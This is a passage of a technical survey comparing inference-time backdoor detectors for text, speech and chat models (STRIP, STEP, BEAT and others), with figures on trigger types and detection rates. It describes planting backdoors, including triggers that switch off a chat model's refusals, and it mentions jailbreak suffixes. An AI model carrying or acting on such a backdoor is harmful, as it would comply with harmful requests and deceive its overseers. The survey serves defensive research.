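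Wei, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *BDMMT*, alter the model instead of the input. They expect the prediction for a triggered input to depend on a few strongly trained neurons and the prediction for a clean input to depend on many, so random damage should change clean predictions more. The defender first plants backdoors in copies of the suspect model, using one trigger made of altered characters, one of words and one of sentences. For each copy, the defender creates 100 mutants, for instance by switching off or exchanging some neurons, and records how much each mutant changes the prediction. The defender then uses their own triggers to train a small neural network to recognise triggered inputs, hoping that the attacker's trigger behaves similarly.

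The hope was largely justified for inserted triggers. When the trigger was ordinary words in a natural sentence, BDMMT caught 89% to 93% of the inputs containing it, at an FRR of 4% to 10%. STRIP and RAP did no better than chance.

Style triggers were harder to detect. After planting a poetic style as a trigger, the defender caught 70% to 92% of inputs in other styles on SST-2 and 76% to 94% on news, but 21% to 79% on hate speech. Wei and colleagues counted only triggered inputs on which the attack had succeeded and clean inputs that the model classified correctly, which makes the task easier. They also chose the kind of damage in trials against known attacks. In the trial with a biblical style, one kind wrongly flagged 54% of clean texts and another about 5%.

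The method also requires the defender to have the model's weights and, in the film-review test, more than 30,000 clean reviews. Checking one input against the three retrained copies and their mutants takes 303 predictions.

### Triggers without trigger words

A syntactic trigger is a sentence structure. Hidden Killer, the best-known attack of this kind, often uses a subordinate clause followed by a comma, a subject and a verb. The attacker might rewrite "The match ended early because of the rain" as "When the rain came, the match ended early." The new sentence uses ordinary words and keeps the meaning. According to *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025), the attacker chooses a structure that is rare in the data and uses a paraphrasing model to put training texts into it.

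The rarity of a grammatical trigger matters because clean text can contain the same structure. Chen and colleagues used verb tenses as triggers. Changing "manages" to "will have been managing" triggered the backdoor in nearly all short film reviews. The present perfect, as in "has managed", worked almost as well on short reviews, 5.3% of which already contain it. On the longer IMDB reviews, 44% of which contain it, the success rate and the accuracy on clean reviews both fell by about 10%. A common structure is less conspicuous, but the training data then contains too many clean examples that contradict the backdoor.

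A style trigger is a writing style, such as that of the Bible or Shakespeare, that the attacker applies with a rewriting model. Its signal is spread across vocabulary, word order and tone. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) narrows the trigger to single attributes of style that are harder to notice, and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses styles and sentence structures as triggers in generative models.

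Triggers made of grammar or style are difficult for the older detectors. ONION has no odd word to remove. The words STRIP borrows from other texts can break up the structure, and the word RAP adds at the front changes how the sentence begins.

*Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) tested five sentence structures as triggers on three BERT-type models and three datasets. Across the 45 cases, STRIP's highest recall was 43%, with 28% of clean texts also flagged, and RAP's was 8%.

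Grammar alone does not explain these figures. In the same tests, RAP caught at most 3% and STRIP at most 24% of texts with an inserted rare word, a kind of trigger that RAP had almost never missed in 2021. The set-up must have hurt both detectors. Li and colleagues used the OpenBackdoor toolkit, whose version of STRIP makes only five copies by default. The study therefore shows that these implementations fail on syntactic triggers, but not how well a well-tuned STRIP or RAP would perform.

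### Replacing the content and keeping the grammar

Li and colleagues' own method keeps the parts of a text that are likely to carry a trigger and replaces the rest. It keeps punctuation, function words such as "when", "if" and "the", and any word outside the most frequent fifth of the vocabulary.

1. Feed each common content word to the classifier by itself, and list the 5% most strongly associated with each label.
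2. For a new text, choose a label other than the predicted one.
3. Replace every content word with a random word from that label's list, matching nouns with nouns and verbs with verbs.
4. Make ten such versions and count those that keep the original label with a probability above 90%.
5. Flag the text if more than 80% of the versions do.

In one example, "a loving little film of considerable appeal" becomes "a cutting little crazy of mad drag". The label changes from positive to negative, so the method treats the text as clean. The triggered sentence "when you're in mind by heart, his story is in pain" becomes "when you're in anger by void, his rumor sucks in pain". The model still labels it positive, which reveals the backdoor. Like STRIP, the method looks for predictions that stay stable under perturbation, but its perturbation preserves the grammar.

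Recall for the five structures was between 84.5% and 100%. ONION's ranged from 1% to 31%. The FRR can be worked out from the other figures, since Li and colleagues used equal numbers of clean and triggered texts:

FRR = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For the BERT base model, this gives a rate of 7% to 14% on SST-2 and 2% to 7% on the other two datasets. The rate is higher on SST-2 possibly because its film reviews are short sentences with few replaceable words, so the original evidence stays in place.

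Li and colleagues also tested heavy attacks, poisoning 20% of the training texts in two datasets and 10% in the third. A subtler attack might leave a weaker backdoor that survives fewer substitutions. Even at these poisoning rates, style triggers were difficult to detect. Recall was 87% to 90% on encyclopaedia entries, 69% to 82% on news and 40% to 48% on film reviews, where the attack succeeded only 66% of the time. Against BITE, an attack that gradually adds ordinary words associated with the target label, recall on film reviews was 13% to 30%. These words may be common content words, in which case the method replaces them along with everything else.

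The methods ask very different things of a perturbation:

| Method | What must survive | What must be lost | Sign of a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Enough of the trigger | Evidence for a clean text's label | Confident predictions |
| MDP | The general meaning | The trigger, in some copies | Uneven changes |
| ParaFuzz | The meaning | The trigger | A changed label |
| BadNL's test | The trigger | The original sentiment | A small change |
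| Token substitution | Grammar and rare words | The meaning of content words | An unchanged label |
| BDMMT | The backdoor's neurons | Other parts of the model | Small changes |

### When a paraphrase causes false alarms

A detector like ParaFuzz flags a clean text whenever rewriting changes its label, and the defender has no threshold to adjust. On the TrojAI models, the average precision and recall imply an FRR of about 6%, assuming equal numbers of clean and triggered texts. For one model it was about 14%.

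Paraphrasing can change a clean text's label for several reasons. A lukewarm review may be so close to the decision boundary that any rewording changes its label. An instruction to use a gossipy tone can make mild criticism sound harsher. The paraphrase may also drop the detail that determined the class, or lead the classifier to the correct label for a text it had originally misclassified.

Generating three paraphrases of a text and flagging it only when at least two change the label would reduce a 6% error rate to about 1% if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because paraphrases of a borderline text are also borderline.

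Li and colleagues tried a stricter form of rewriting that puts all texts into one common structure. On SST-2 with BERT base, it caught 21% to 52% of the syntactic triggers, and the published precision implies that it flagged 17% to 19% of clean sentences. On encyclopaedia entries, the implied FRR ranged from 16% to 60%, depending on which structure the attacker had used. Loss of detail alone is unlikely to explain this range, since the clean texts came from the same collection each time. The common structure may have resembled some of the triggers, so that rewriting a clean text activated the backdoor. By contrast, translating texts into French and back left most sentence structures unchanged and caught at most 28.2% of the syntactic triggers.

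### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Paraphrasing models have improved greatly since GPT-3.5, but preserving the meaning of a text can still preserve the trigger. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) tested paraphrasing as a defence for models that write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded about 89% of the time on average. Paraphrasing the request reduced this to 24% on one of the two benchmarks. GPT-5 sometimes copied inserted trigger words into the paraphrase, and it could change the trigger "security" to "secure" or "safe", which might still activate the backdoor. A detector that relies on a change in the output would miss such inputs.

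*Probe before You Talk* (2025) uses deletion and back-translation as baselines for protecting chat models. Because there are no labels to compare, it measures how similar in meaning the answers are before and after each change. The paper notes that deleting one word at a time can expose only one-word triggers, and that back-translation depends on assumptions about both the trigger and the clean data.

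Style triggers still defeat searches for odd words. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), the attacker spreads an emotional tone over the whole sentence. The attack still succeeded at least 98.25% of the time on the four main models after ONION removed suspicious words, and ONION did little better than random guessing.

In 2026, Liu and Zou added checks against attackers who also manipulate explanations, and these checks again use perturbation, in a different form. The defender asks the model to quote the words that support its label, then has it classify the quotations alone, the text without them, and up to five separate pieces of the text. A short trigger may control the label of a whole news article while the model still assigns most pieces their true topic when it classifies them separately. This reasoning suits a trigger confined to one place, but a style or a repeated sentence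 structure would be present in every piece. Liu and Zou tested only inserted triggers.

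## Speech experiments across kinds of trigger, in files and in rooms

An attacker can create the speech equivalent of a style trigger by changing how a whole recording sounds, without adding a distinct sound. *Pmeta-TLA* (2026), a paper on attacking speech classifiers, separates triggers that disturb the signal from triggers that change a component of speech, such as pitch, timbre or prosody. Listeners notice the first kind more easily, so attackers have a reason to prefer the second. The first speech experiments used only added noise, but researchers have since built detectors specifically for speech and tested them on a wider range of triggers.

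### What each trigger does to a recording

The widest comparison so far is the one by Wang and colleagues, who tested their STEP detector on seven attacks:

| Attack | Change to the recording |
|---|---|
| SineTone | Adds a steady tone of one frequency |
| Ultrasonic | Adds a very high tone |
| Natural | Adds a sound from the environment |
| PBSM | Raises the pitch and uses sound masking to hide the change |
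| JingleBack | Applies a musical effect to the whole recording |
| EmoBack | Gives the voice a particular emotional tone |
| TrojanRoom | Adds the echoes of a particular room |

Despite its name, the "Ultrasonic" trigger reaches the model as a high tone that people could hear if it were loud enough. A digital recording cannot contain frequencies above half its sampling rate. The speech collections in this comparison have 16,000 samples per second, so they contain nothing above 8 kHz, which is well within human hearing.

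In *EmoBack*, Schoof, Koffas and colleagues (2024) call a steady tone a static trigger because it adds energy at the same frequency in every recording. They call an emotional tone of voice a dynamic trigger because sadness changes each voice and sentence differently. They tested STRIP-ViTA on models that identify speakers, with neutral or sad speech as the trigger. Even when they let one of the two error rates rise to 25% or 50%, the other stayed high. For their most successful attack, clean and triggered recordings had very similar entropy scores. They had poisoned 10% of the training data, so the failure was not due to having too few poisoned examples.

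### SpeechGuard: a fixed volume for the added sound

Xin and Lv (2026), in *SpeechGuard*, combine detection with an attempt to repair flagged recordings. They first presented the work at a conference in 2024. Their detector, S-STRIP, keeps the entropy score and changes only how the second sound is added. Gao and colleagues had added the second recording at its original volume, so a loud one could drown out a quiet input and a quiet one could leave a loud input almost undisturbed. S-STRIP adjusts the volume of the added sound p to that of the input x:

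x_mixed = x + αp, where α = √(Σx² / (10^(q/10) Σp²))

Here q is the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. Xin and Lv set it to 10, which gives the input ten times the power of the added sound. For two equally loud recordings, this is the same balance as a mixing coefficient a of about 0.76, compared with 0.5 when the recordings are simply added. S-STRIP's perturbation is therefore more consistent across recordings than the original, but also milder.

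They tested it on recognising ten spoken commands and on recognising ten digits, using a small CNN and an LSTM with attention. They poisoned only 1% of the training data, and the attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time. The "ultrasonic" trigger was a 6 kHz tone, which they describe as inaudible although most people can hear that frequency. The table gives the false acceptance rate (FAR) at a false rejection rate (FRR) of 1%.

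| Trigger | Commands, CNN | Commands, LSTM | Digits, CNN | Digits, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 2.90% | 0% | 5.85% |
| Environmental noise | 1.50% | 16.10% | 0% | 11.40% |
| 6 kHz tone | 0.70% | 9.95% | 1.5% | 7.30% |

S-STRIP missed more triggered recordings with the LSTM than with the CNN in all six comparisons. Gao and colleagues had seen the same difference on consumer complaints, but with only one model of each type. Because the difference appeared again on other data, it is less likely to be due to chance.

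A higher threshold did not always help much. For random noise on the digit LSTM, raising the FRR from 1% to 5% lowered the FAR only from 5.85% to 5.55%. The triggered recordings that were still missed must have entropy scores well inside the clean range, probably because the added sound stopped the trigger from working.

Xin and Lv give no results for unmodified STRIP on these models, so the benefit of the fixed volume is unknown. All three triggers were added sounds, a kind of trigger that unmodified STRIP already detects fairly well.

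### Removing the trigger from flagged recordings

Rejecting a flagged recording is inconvenient for a legitimate user, so SpeechGuard tries to remove the trigger and run the model again. An ideal mask would keep every point in the recording's spectrogram where the speech has more energy than the trigger and set the rest to zero. SpeechGuard trains a small autoencoder to predict this mask from five neighbouring time frames.

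After this repair, the three triggers succeeded between 0.35% and 9.38% of the time. The model correctly labeled 86% to 95% of recordings that had contained environmental noise or the tone, but only about 61% of the commands and 73% to 87% of the digits that had contained random noise. Random noise has energy at nearly all frequencies, so a mask that removes it also removes much of the speech.

Clean recordings flagged by mistake go through the same repair. In the worst case, repair lowered accuracy on clean commands by 36 percentage points. If the detector flags only 5% of clean recordings, accuracy across all clean recordings falls by less than two points, which is better than rejecting the 5% outright.

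A softer mask, which reduces the energy at doubtful points instead of removing it, kept more of the speech but worked less well. Xin and Lv think that backdoored models respond to whatever remains of the trigger.

The training procedure is hard to carry out in practice. Xin and Lv calculate the correct masks by comparing 100 flagged recordings with matching clean ones, which typically have the same label. A defender has no trigger-free copy of an attacker's recording. The defender also can't tell the true label from the model's output, so someone would have to listen to the recordings to find matches. The approach also assumes that the trigger and the speech occupy different parts of the spectrogram, which isn't true when the trigger is an emotional tone or a room echo.

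### STEP: two kinds of perturbation

STEP needs only hard-label access. For each recording, it proceeds as follows.

1. Run the model and note the predicted label.
2. Mix the recording with random clean recordings at three mixing levels, with five draws at each level.
3. For each level, calculate the flip rate, which is the share of mixtures whose label differs from the original one.
4. Apply eleven mild distortions to the original recording and note for each whether the label changes.
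5. Give the three flip rates to one anomaly detector and the eleven yes-or-no results to another.
6. Combine the two scores and flag the recording if the result is above a threshold.

The mild distortions include background noise, added echo, echo removal, resampling, filtering out high frequencies and speed changes. The three flip rates might be 0, 0 and 0.2 for a recording with an added tone, and 0.2, 0.6 and 1 for a clean recording. With five draws at each level, each rate can take only six values, so the profile is fairly coarse.

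Both anomaly detectors are one-class support vector machines (SVMs) trained only on clean recordings. Each finds a boundary with most of the clean profiles on one side and flags profiles on the other side as suspicious.

STEP rescales each score to lie between 0 and 1. It then chooses the weights from the variance of the scores on clean recordings. If σ_B² is the variance for mixing and σ_P² the variance for mild distortion, the mixing score has the weight

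β = (1/σ_B²) / (1/σ_P² + 1/σ_B²)

and the other score has the weight 1 − β. With variances of 0.01 for mixing and 0.04 for mild distortion, for example, the mixing score would get a weight of 0.8.

This rule requires no triggered recordings, but a score with low variance on clean speech may not detect triggers. A useless score that was nearly the same for every recording, clean or triggered, would get almost all the weight. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the rule works.

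### Results on seven triggers

The main experiment used an x-vector network, a common type of speaker-recognition model, to identify 251 people from audiobook recordings in the LibriSpeech collection. The attacks succeeded 95.8% to 100% of the time. STRIP used ten mixtures per recording and, unlike STEP, had access to the model's probabilities.

| Attack | STRIP AUROC | STRIP EER | STEP AUROC | STEP EER |
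|---|---|---|---|---|
| SineTone | 99.97% | 0.77% | 99.97% | 0.51% |
| Ultrasonic | 99.97% | 0.52% | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| Natural | 100.00% | 0.12% | 99.85% | 0.31% |
| PBSM | 91.61% | 14.51% | 97.34% | 8.47% |
| JingleBack | 88.42% | 18.97% | 94.96% | 8.13% |
| EmoBack | 76.56% | 29.67% | 97.65% | 6.78% |
| TrojanRoom | 76.23% | 30.19% | 95.67% | 7.53% |
| Average | 90.39% | 13.54% | 97.92% | 4.54% |

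STRIP works as well as STEP on added sounds, so a defender who has the model's probabilities and expects only such triggers gains little from STEP. STEP outperforms STRIP on triggers that change the whole recording, but its equal error rate (EER) on them is still between 6.8% and 8.5%. At that rate, it rejects about one in thirteen clean recordings and misses the same share of triggered ones.

Wang and colleagues also tested the two kinds of perturbation separately. Mixing alone had an AUROC of 99.84% for the sine tone and 99.86% for natural sounds, but only 56.61% for emotional triggers and 58.13% for room triggers. Mild distortion alone had an AUROC of 94.37% for emotional triggers, 94.04% for room triggers and 89.52% for the sine tone, where its EER was 17.47%.

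Combining them slightly raised the AUROC for the emotional and room triggers, but mild distortion alone gave a slightly better EER (6.60% and 6.56%). The results for mixing alone are well below STRIP's 76% on the same two triggers, although both methods mix in other voices. Access to the probabilities may explain the difference, since a model can become less certain about a clean recording without changing its label. The mixing levels may also have differed.

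### Why changing the volume and masking short segments failed

Wang and colleagues also tested SCALE-UP, an image method that multiplies all the pixel values and checks whether the prediction stays the same. For speech, they multiplied the amplitude of each recording by five factors from 1.2 to 2. The AUROC was about 50% for every trigger.

The reason is that many speech models first rescale each recording to a standard loudness. If ‖x‖ is the overall level of recording x, the model actually receives x/‖x‖. Multiplying x by a positive factor c gives

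cx / ‖cx‖ = x / ‖x‖

The copies are therefore identical after the model rescales them, and comparing its predictions on them gives no information. In a separate test on a model without rescaling, SCALE-UP had an AUROC above 98%. So whether SCALE-UP fails depends on how a speech system prepares its input, which a customer with hard-label access may not know.

NEO, another image method, hides part of the input. The audio version replaced ten random 100-millisecond segments, one at a time, with noise of the same loudness, and it also did no better than chance. Masking one segment leaves most of a room echo or an emotional tone in place. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) had already pointed out in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* that NEO assumes a localised trigger.

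This account does not fully explain NEO's AUROC of 50.14% on natural sounds, which Wang and colleagues describe as localised. But many LibriSpeech recordings last more than ten seconds, and ten masked segments of 100 milliseconds cover at most one second. Most of the masks would miss a short trigger, and a single mask would leave part of a longer one in place. Longer masks, or more of them, might work better.

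### Why TeCo's scores came out backwards

Liu and colleagues' method, TeCo, had an average AUROC of only 22.82% in Wang and colleagues' tests. On room triggers the average was 4.77%, which means TeCo nearly always rated clean recordings as more suspicious than triggered ones.

For each type of distortion, TeCo increases the severity from 1 to 5 and records the first level at which the label changes, or 6 if it never does. Its score is the standard deviation of these levels, and a high score suggests a trigger. Liu and colleagues had found that clean images tend to lose their labels at similar levels for all distortions, whereas a triggered image may keep its label under some distortions and lose it immediately under others.

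The scores for five distortions might look like this:

| Behaviour | Levels at which the label changes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 3, 4, 5, 3, 6 | 1.17 |
| Trigger survives everything | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0 |
| Trigger fails immediately | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Trigger survives three distortions, fails under two | 6, 6, 6, 1, 1 | 2.45 |

Triggered recordings could have scored lower than clean ones because their triggers either survived every distortion or failed under every distortion. Wang and colleagues favour the first explanation and say that the distortions disrupted clean speech more than the triggers. But they built half of STEP on the opposite expectation, that mild distortion breaks triggers more easily than it disrupts clean speech.

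TeCo used a range of severities, and some of its distortions may have been harsher than STEP's, so both claims could be true. But most of the evidence suggests that the triggers in these experiments were robust. Wang and colleagues trained the models with standard data augmentation, which for speech usually means adding noise or echoes to the training recordings or changing their speed. A backdoor learned this way should withstand similar distortions later. Chen and colleagues, who designed the room trigger, report that it resists disruption. Schoof and colleagues found that reducing the precision of the audio lowered accuracy on clean speech, but a sad tone of voice still activated the backdoor.

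The mathematics of STEP's second detector also supports this explanation. The detector, a linear one-class SVM, calculates a weighted sum of a recording's features and treats low sums as abnormal. Each feature is 1 if the label changed and 0 if it didn't. The weights can't be negative because they are sums of nonnegative multiples of the clean training profiles. More label changes can therefore only make a recording look more normal.

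If Wang and colleagues used the features in this form, the detector could not have detected fragility. It would flag recordings whose labels changed unusually rarely, and its 94% AUROC on emotional and room triggers would be evidence of over-robustness. Rescaling the features could change this conclusion, but they do not mention doing so. The flip rates of clean and triggered recordings under each distortion would settle the question, but they published only detection scores.

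TeCo did work on the Ultrasonic trigger, with an AUROC of 85.36%. It was designed to find triggers that survive some changes to the input but not others, and a high tone can survive added noise but disappear when the defender filters out high frequencies, as in the last row of the table.

If STEP relies on fragility as well as over-robustness, an attacker who knows about it has to avoid both. If it mainly detects over-robustness, the attacker may only need a weaker backdoor, whose triggered recordings lose their labels about as often as clean ones when perturbed. Wang and colleagues did not test an attack designed to evade STEP.

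### Other models and tasks

STEP kept the same settings when Wang and colleagues changed the model and the task. It only needed new clean profiles for each model.

| Model and task | AUROC | EER |
|---|---|---|
| x-vector, speaker recognition | 97.92% | 4.54% |
| ECAPA-TDNN, speaker recognition | 98.32% | 3.59% |
| x-vector, spoken commands | 97.5% | 4.4% |
| CNN, spoken commands | 92.6% | 10.6% |
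| Recurrent network, spoken commands | 91.5% | 11.7% |

The errors more than doubled with the last two models. The x-vector network did well on the same commands, so the change of model is the more likely cause.

STEP also achieved an AUROC of 99.8% and an EER of 1.2% on speaker verification, where a system decides whether a voice belongs to a registered user. But the only trigger in this test was equivalent to a steady tone, the easiest kind to detect in the main experiment.

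Systems that transcribe speech are a harder case, because a small distortion may change only one word in a long sentence. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring how similar the transcripts are instead of counting changed labels, but they have not tried it.

### The strength of the planted backdoors

Wang and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training recordings. This is a lot for an attacker who can only slip files into someone else's collection, and a developer who checked 20 random recordings would come across about four poisoned ones.

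Attacks that use simple added sounds need far less poisoned data. Xin and Lv's attacks worked at a 1% poisoning rate, but attacks that alter the voice may need more. In the original emotional attack, 10% poisoning gave success rates of 52% to 76% on an x-vector network with English speech, and 5% poisoning lowered one of those success rates to 45%. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023) report that *MasterKey*, an attack on speaker verification, had success rates of 100% with 15% poisoning and about 50% with 3%.

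When Wang and colleagues reproduced the emotional attack, it succeeded 100% of the time. They doubled the poisoning rate and modified the prosody of audiobook recordings, whereas Schoof and colleagues had used collections of emotional speech. An artificial change is probably more uniform than real sadness, which varies between speakers. STEP's results therefore apply to strong versions of these attacks. A weaker backdoor would be less useful to the attacker, but perhaps also harder to detect.

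### BackdoorMBTI: one benchmark for images, text and speech

Most studies test a detector on one kind of data, with their own models and settings. In *BackdoorMBTI*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2025) provide a common set of attacks and defences, including STRIP, for images, text and audio. Their main comparison includes four attacks on BERT, using film-review sentences from SST-2, and four on a small CNN that recognises 35 spoken commands. They poisoned 10% of the training data.

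They conclude that STRIP performs well across all three kinds of data, and they point to its high recall. But recall is informative only alongside the FRR, which they do not report. It can be calculated from the accuracy, recall and F1 scores that they do report. All eight results fit a test set with about 9.5% triggered inputs, and they imply the following rates:

| Data and attack | Triggered inputs flagged | Clean inputs flagged |
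|---|---|---|
| Text, inserted rare word | 99% | 44% |
| Text, inserted sentence | 88% | 39% |
| Text, poisoned weights | 87% | 40% |
| Text, sentence structure | 71% | 38% |
| Speech, blended sound | 38% | 36% |
| Speech, ambient sound | 47% | 49% |
| Speech, musical style | 43% | 43% |
| Speech, ultrasonic tone | 62% | 62% |

STRIP did no better than chance on speech, flagging clean and triggered recordings about equally often. It separated clean text from triggered text, but rejected about two in five clean sentences.

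The failure on the tone is surprising, since Wang and colleagues measured an AUROC of almost 100% for STRIP on a similar trigger. The implementation, the settings or the trained model may explain the difference. When Yu and colleagues randomly changed the labels of 25% of the training data, the same detector caught 86% of recordings with the tone and flagged about 4% of clean ones.

Unreliable labels on the clean examples may explain this improvement. Yu and colleagues changed the labels before they planted the backdoor, so triggered examples still always had the target label. The model could therefore have become less certain about clean speech while remaining certain about triggered speech, and STRIP measures that difference. The other three speech attacks showed no such improvement, so the effect is not dependable.

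The benchmark lets researchers run different methods on the same poisoned data. Its results show that a detector based on a universal principle doesn't necessarily work in every case, and that a published figure for "STRIP on speech" means little without the exact settings.

### From files to loudspeakers

In all the tests so far, the trigger was already in the file the model received. An attacker who plays it in a room has less control, because the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone change the sound. Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram*, report success rates of more than 98.2% in files and 81.0% over the air.

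Wang and colleagues played triggered recordings through a loudspeaker in a meeting room and re-recorded them on three phones. They used three attacks (SineTone, Natural and TrojanRoom) and two tasks, with ten recordings for each combination. The 180 new recordings came from only 60 originals, since each phone recorded the same ones.

All three triggers still worked every time for speaker recognition. For spoken commands, natural sounds also worked every time, room triggers worked 93.3% of the time, and sine tones 90%. STEP detected all 175 successful attacks across both tasks.

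This evidence is encouraging but limited. If the 175 recordings were independent, a perfect result would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1.7% at 95% confidence. But they came from only 60 different originals, so the limit could be as high as 5%. The test also used only one room and did not include the emotional, pitch or musical triggers.

Wang and colleagues did not re-record any clean speech, so the test provides no over-the-air FRR. Re-recording adds noise and echo, which could make a clean file's profile look unusual to a detector trained on the original files. A detector that flagged everything played through a loudspeaker would also have caught all 175 attacks. A useful follow-up would play clean recordings in the same room and count the false alarms.

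The success of the room trigger is also some evidence against the claim that it is fragile. The meeting room added its own echo to the one already in the recording, but the backdoor still responded in at least 93% of cases. The combined echo differs mathematically from the original trigger, but evidently not enough to stop a strongly trained backdoor. A more reverberant room might have a larger effect.

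### Triggers for acoustic foundation models

An acoustic foundation model learns from large amounts of speech and then serves as the starting point for many applications. In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) planted backdoors in two such models, HuBERT and WavLM, each with 95 million parameters. Their triggers were the everyday sounds of a siren, a flute, an oboe and a barking dog.

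The attacker downloads a clean foundation model, alters it and republishes it without knowing how others will use it, so the attack has no target label. Instead, the attacker trains one of the model's inner layers to produce nearly the same list of numbers whenever the trigger is present. That list contains no useful information about the speech, so any application that relies on it should fail. With the siren as the trigger, accuracy at identifying speakers fell from 76.9% to 0.7%.

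Yun and colleagues tested the siren over the air with a speech-recognition system and 204 recordings. In the most realistic version, one loudspeaker played the speech and another played the siren from the opposite side, each a metre from the microphone. The word error rate, roughly the share of words that the system gets wrong, was as follows:

| Condition | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
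| Speech in a file | 11.2% | 11.5% |
| Speech and siren in a file | 13.8% | 99.9% |
| Speech played in the room | 15.3% | 16.6% |
| Speech and siren from separate loudspeakers | 24.8% | 82.7% |

The siren itself therefore caused some errors, but the backdoor caused most of them. This test gives stronger evidence that the attack is practical than a test that plays back a finished recording, because the speech and the siren came from separate places and mixed in the air. The siren did not need to start at a particular moment, because the attacker had trained the model with it at random positions.

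Deleting parts of the recording did not help. When Yun and colleagues removed 20% of the time frames, the word error rate rose from 11.4% to 17.8% on clean speech and remained above 98% on triggered speech. Removing 40% raised the rate on clean speech to 83.2%.

They also trained a backdoor to respond to a beep followed by a bark. The word error rate was 81.9% with this sequence, 12.5% with the order reversed, and no more than 14.9% with either sound alone. This resembles the text trigger that works only when all its words are present. If a defender mixes in another voice, both sounds remain in the right order, but masking either one might keep the backdoor from activating.

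Yun and colleagues did not test STRIP, STEP or any other detector that compares predictions across perturbed copies. Such a detector would need changes, because transcripts have no fixed set of labels, but it might still work. If the siren still triggers the backdoor when the recording is mixed with other voices, the foundation model should produce nearly the same internal representations for each mixture. The transcripts would then be wrong in similar ways, whereas transcripts of clean speech would change with the added voice.

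## Experiments on models that generate language

A model that writes text has no fixed list of labels, so the defender has to decide what counts as a changed answer. If a chat model answers the same question in ten different wordings and the defender treats each wording as a separate class, the answers have the highest possible entropy even though they all mean the same thing. Using the probabilities of the answer's first word doesn't solve the problem, because a model that splits its probability between "Yes" and "Certainly" looks uncertain even though both words give the same answer.

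Some backdoors produce one fixed text whenever the trigger is present. STRIP's reasoning still applies to these, since the text should stay the same when the defender changes the rest of the prompt. Other backdoors switch off a chat model's refusals, so that the model complies with any harmful request that contains the trigger. Because the answer depends on the request, it changes when the defender perturbs the request, whether or not the trigger is present.

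*Probe before You Talk* tests a STRIP-like detector against this kind of backdoor. The researchers appended a harmless question about flying a kite to each prompt and measured how much the probabilities for the first word of the answer changed. The changes for triggered and clean prompts overlapped heavily. The test followed STRIP only loosely, since it added one fixed question and replaced no words, but replacing words would also change the meaning of the request.

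### BEAT: adding the input to a known request

BEAT, the detector the paper proposes, relies on refusals, which vary little from one harmful request to the next.

1. Choose a harmful request that the model reliably refuses. This is the probe.
2. Sample ten answers to the probe alone, and store the first ten tokens (words or pieces of words) of each.
3. Append the unknown input to the probe and sample ten more openings.
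4. Convert every opening into a vector that represents its meaning, using a small language model.
5. Measure the distance between the two sets of vectors, and flag the input if the distance is above a threshold.

The probe is a harmful request that the model normally refuses. The model still refuses it when the input that follows is an ordinary question or a second harmful request. If the input contains the trigger, the model stops refusing requests anywhere in the prompt, so it starts to comply with the probe as well. The probe has to be harmful because the trigger hardly affects answers to harmless requests.

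BEAT uses the unknown input to perturb a known request, whereas STRIP uses known material to perturb the unknown input. Because BEAT leaves the input intact, any trigger words remain in it. The defender also needs only the model's text output, not its probabilities.

The distance in step 5 is the earth mover's distance, named after the least work needed to turn one pile of earth into another. Let v_i be the vectors of the K stored openings, w_j those of the K new ones, and d the cosine distance between two vectors. The distance between the sets is

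D = min Σ f_ij d(v_i, w_j)

where the f_ij are nonnegative, and each row and each column of them adds up to 1/K. For two sets of equal size, this is the average distance when each old opening is paired with a new one as cheaply as possible. Suppose that two refusals are typically 0.1 apart, and a refusal and a compliant opening 0.9 apart. If all ten new openings are refusals, D is 0.1. If eight of them comply, D is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.74.

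The choice of measure made little difference. In tests with three triggers on one model, the earth mover's distance gave an average AUROC of 99.9%, compared with 99.3% for a model that judges whether two texts contradict each other and 99.1% for counting the first words of the answers. Sampling more than ten tokens made detection worse, because the tested model gives different reasons for refusing each time.

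### Results for BEAT

The researchers tested eight attacks. They planted three while fine-tuning two open models and GPT-3.5-turbo, using a word, a phrase and a long literary quotation as triggers. The other five came from published models whose makers had corrupted the human feedback used in training. The table gives the average AUROC on two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct.

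| Detector | Fine-tuning attacks, AdvBench | Fine-tuning attacks, MaliciousInstruct | Feedback attacks, AdvBench | Feedback attacks, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAT | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| ONION | 85.1% | 78.4% | 88.9% | 77.6% |
| Deleting single words | 83.9% | 76.0% | 82.6% | 89.0% |
| Back-translation | 87.3% | 90.1% | 81.0% | 95.6% |

BEAT's overall average is 99.6%, and it caught every triggered input at a false rejection rate (FRR) of 5%. Each of the older detectors averages below 90%. When a model is one that refuses harmful requests, deleting words can make a clean harmful request look as fragile as a triggered one, because the model may stop refusing once the one dangerous word is gone.

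BEAT had more difficulty detecting triggers based on sentence structure, since placing the input after a probe changes the structure of the whole prompt. Its AUROC fell to 93.7% with one probe and rose to 96.5% when the researchers averaged the distances for three probes. ONION, the best of the other detectors, reached 75.8%.

BEAT detects only triggers that switch off refusals. It would miss a backdoor that inserts a security flaw into code or praises a certain product, because the model would still refuse the probe. BEAT also flags inputs that switch off refusals without a backdoor. Its AUROC was 97.0% for "jailbreak" suffixes that work on many harmful requests and 91.0% for suffixes tailored to a single request. A flagged input therefore doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor, although a defender would probably want to block it anyway.

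### Attackers who know about BEAT

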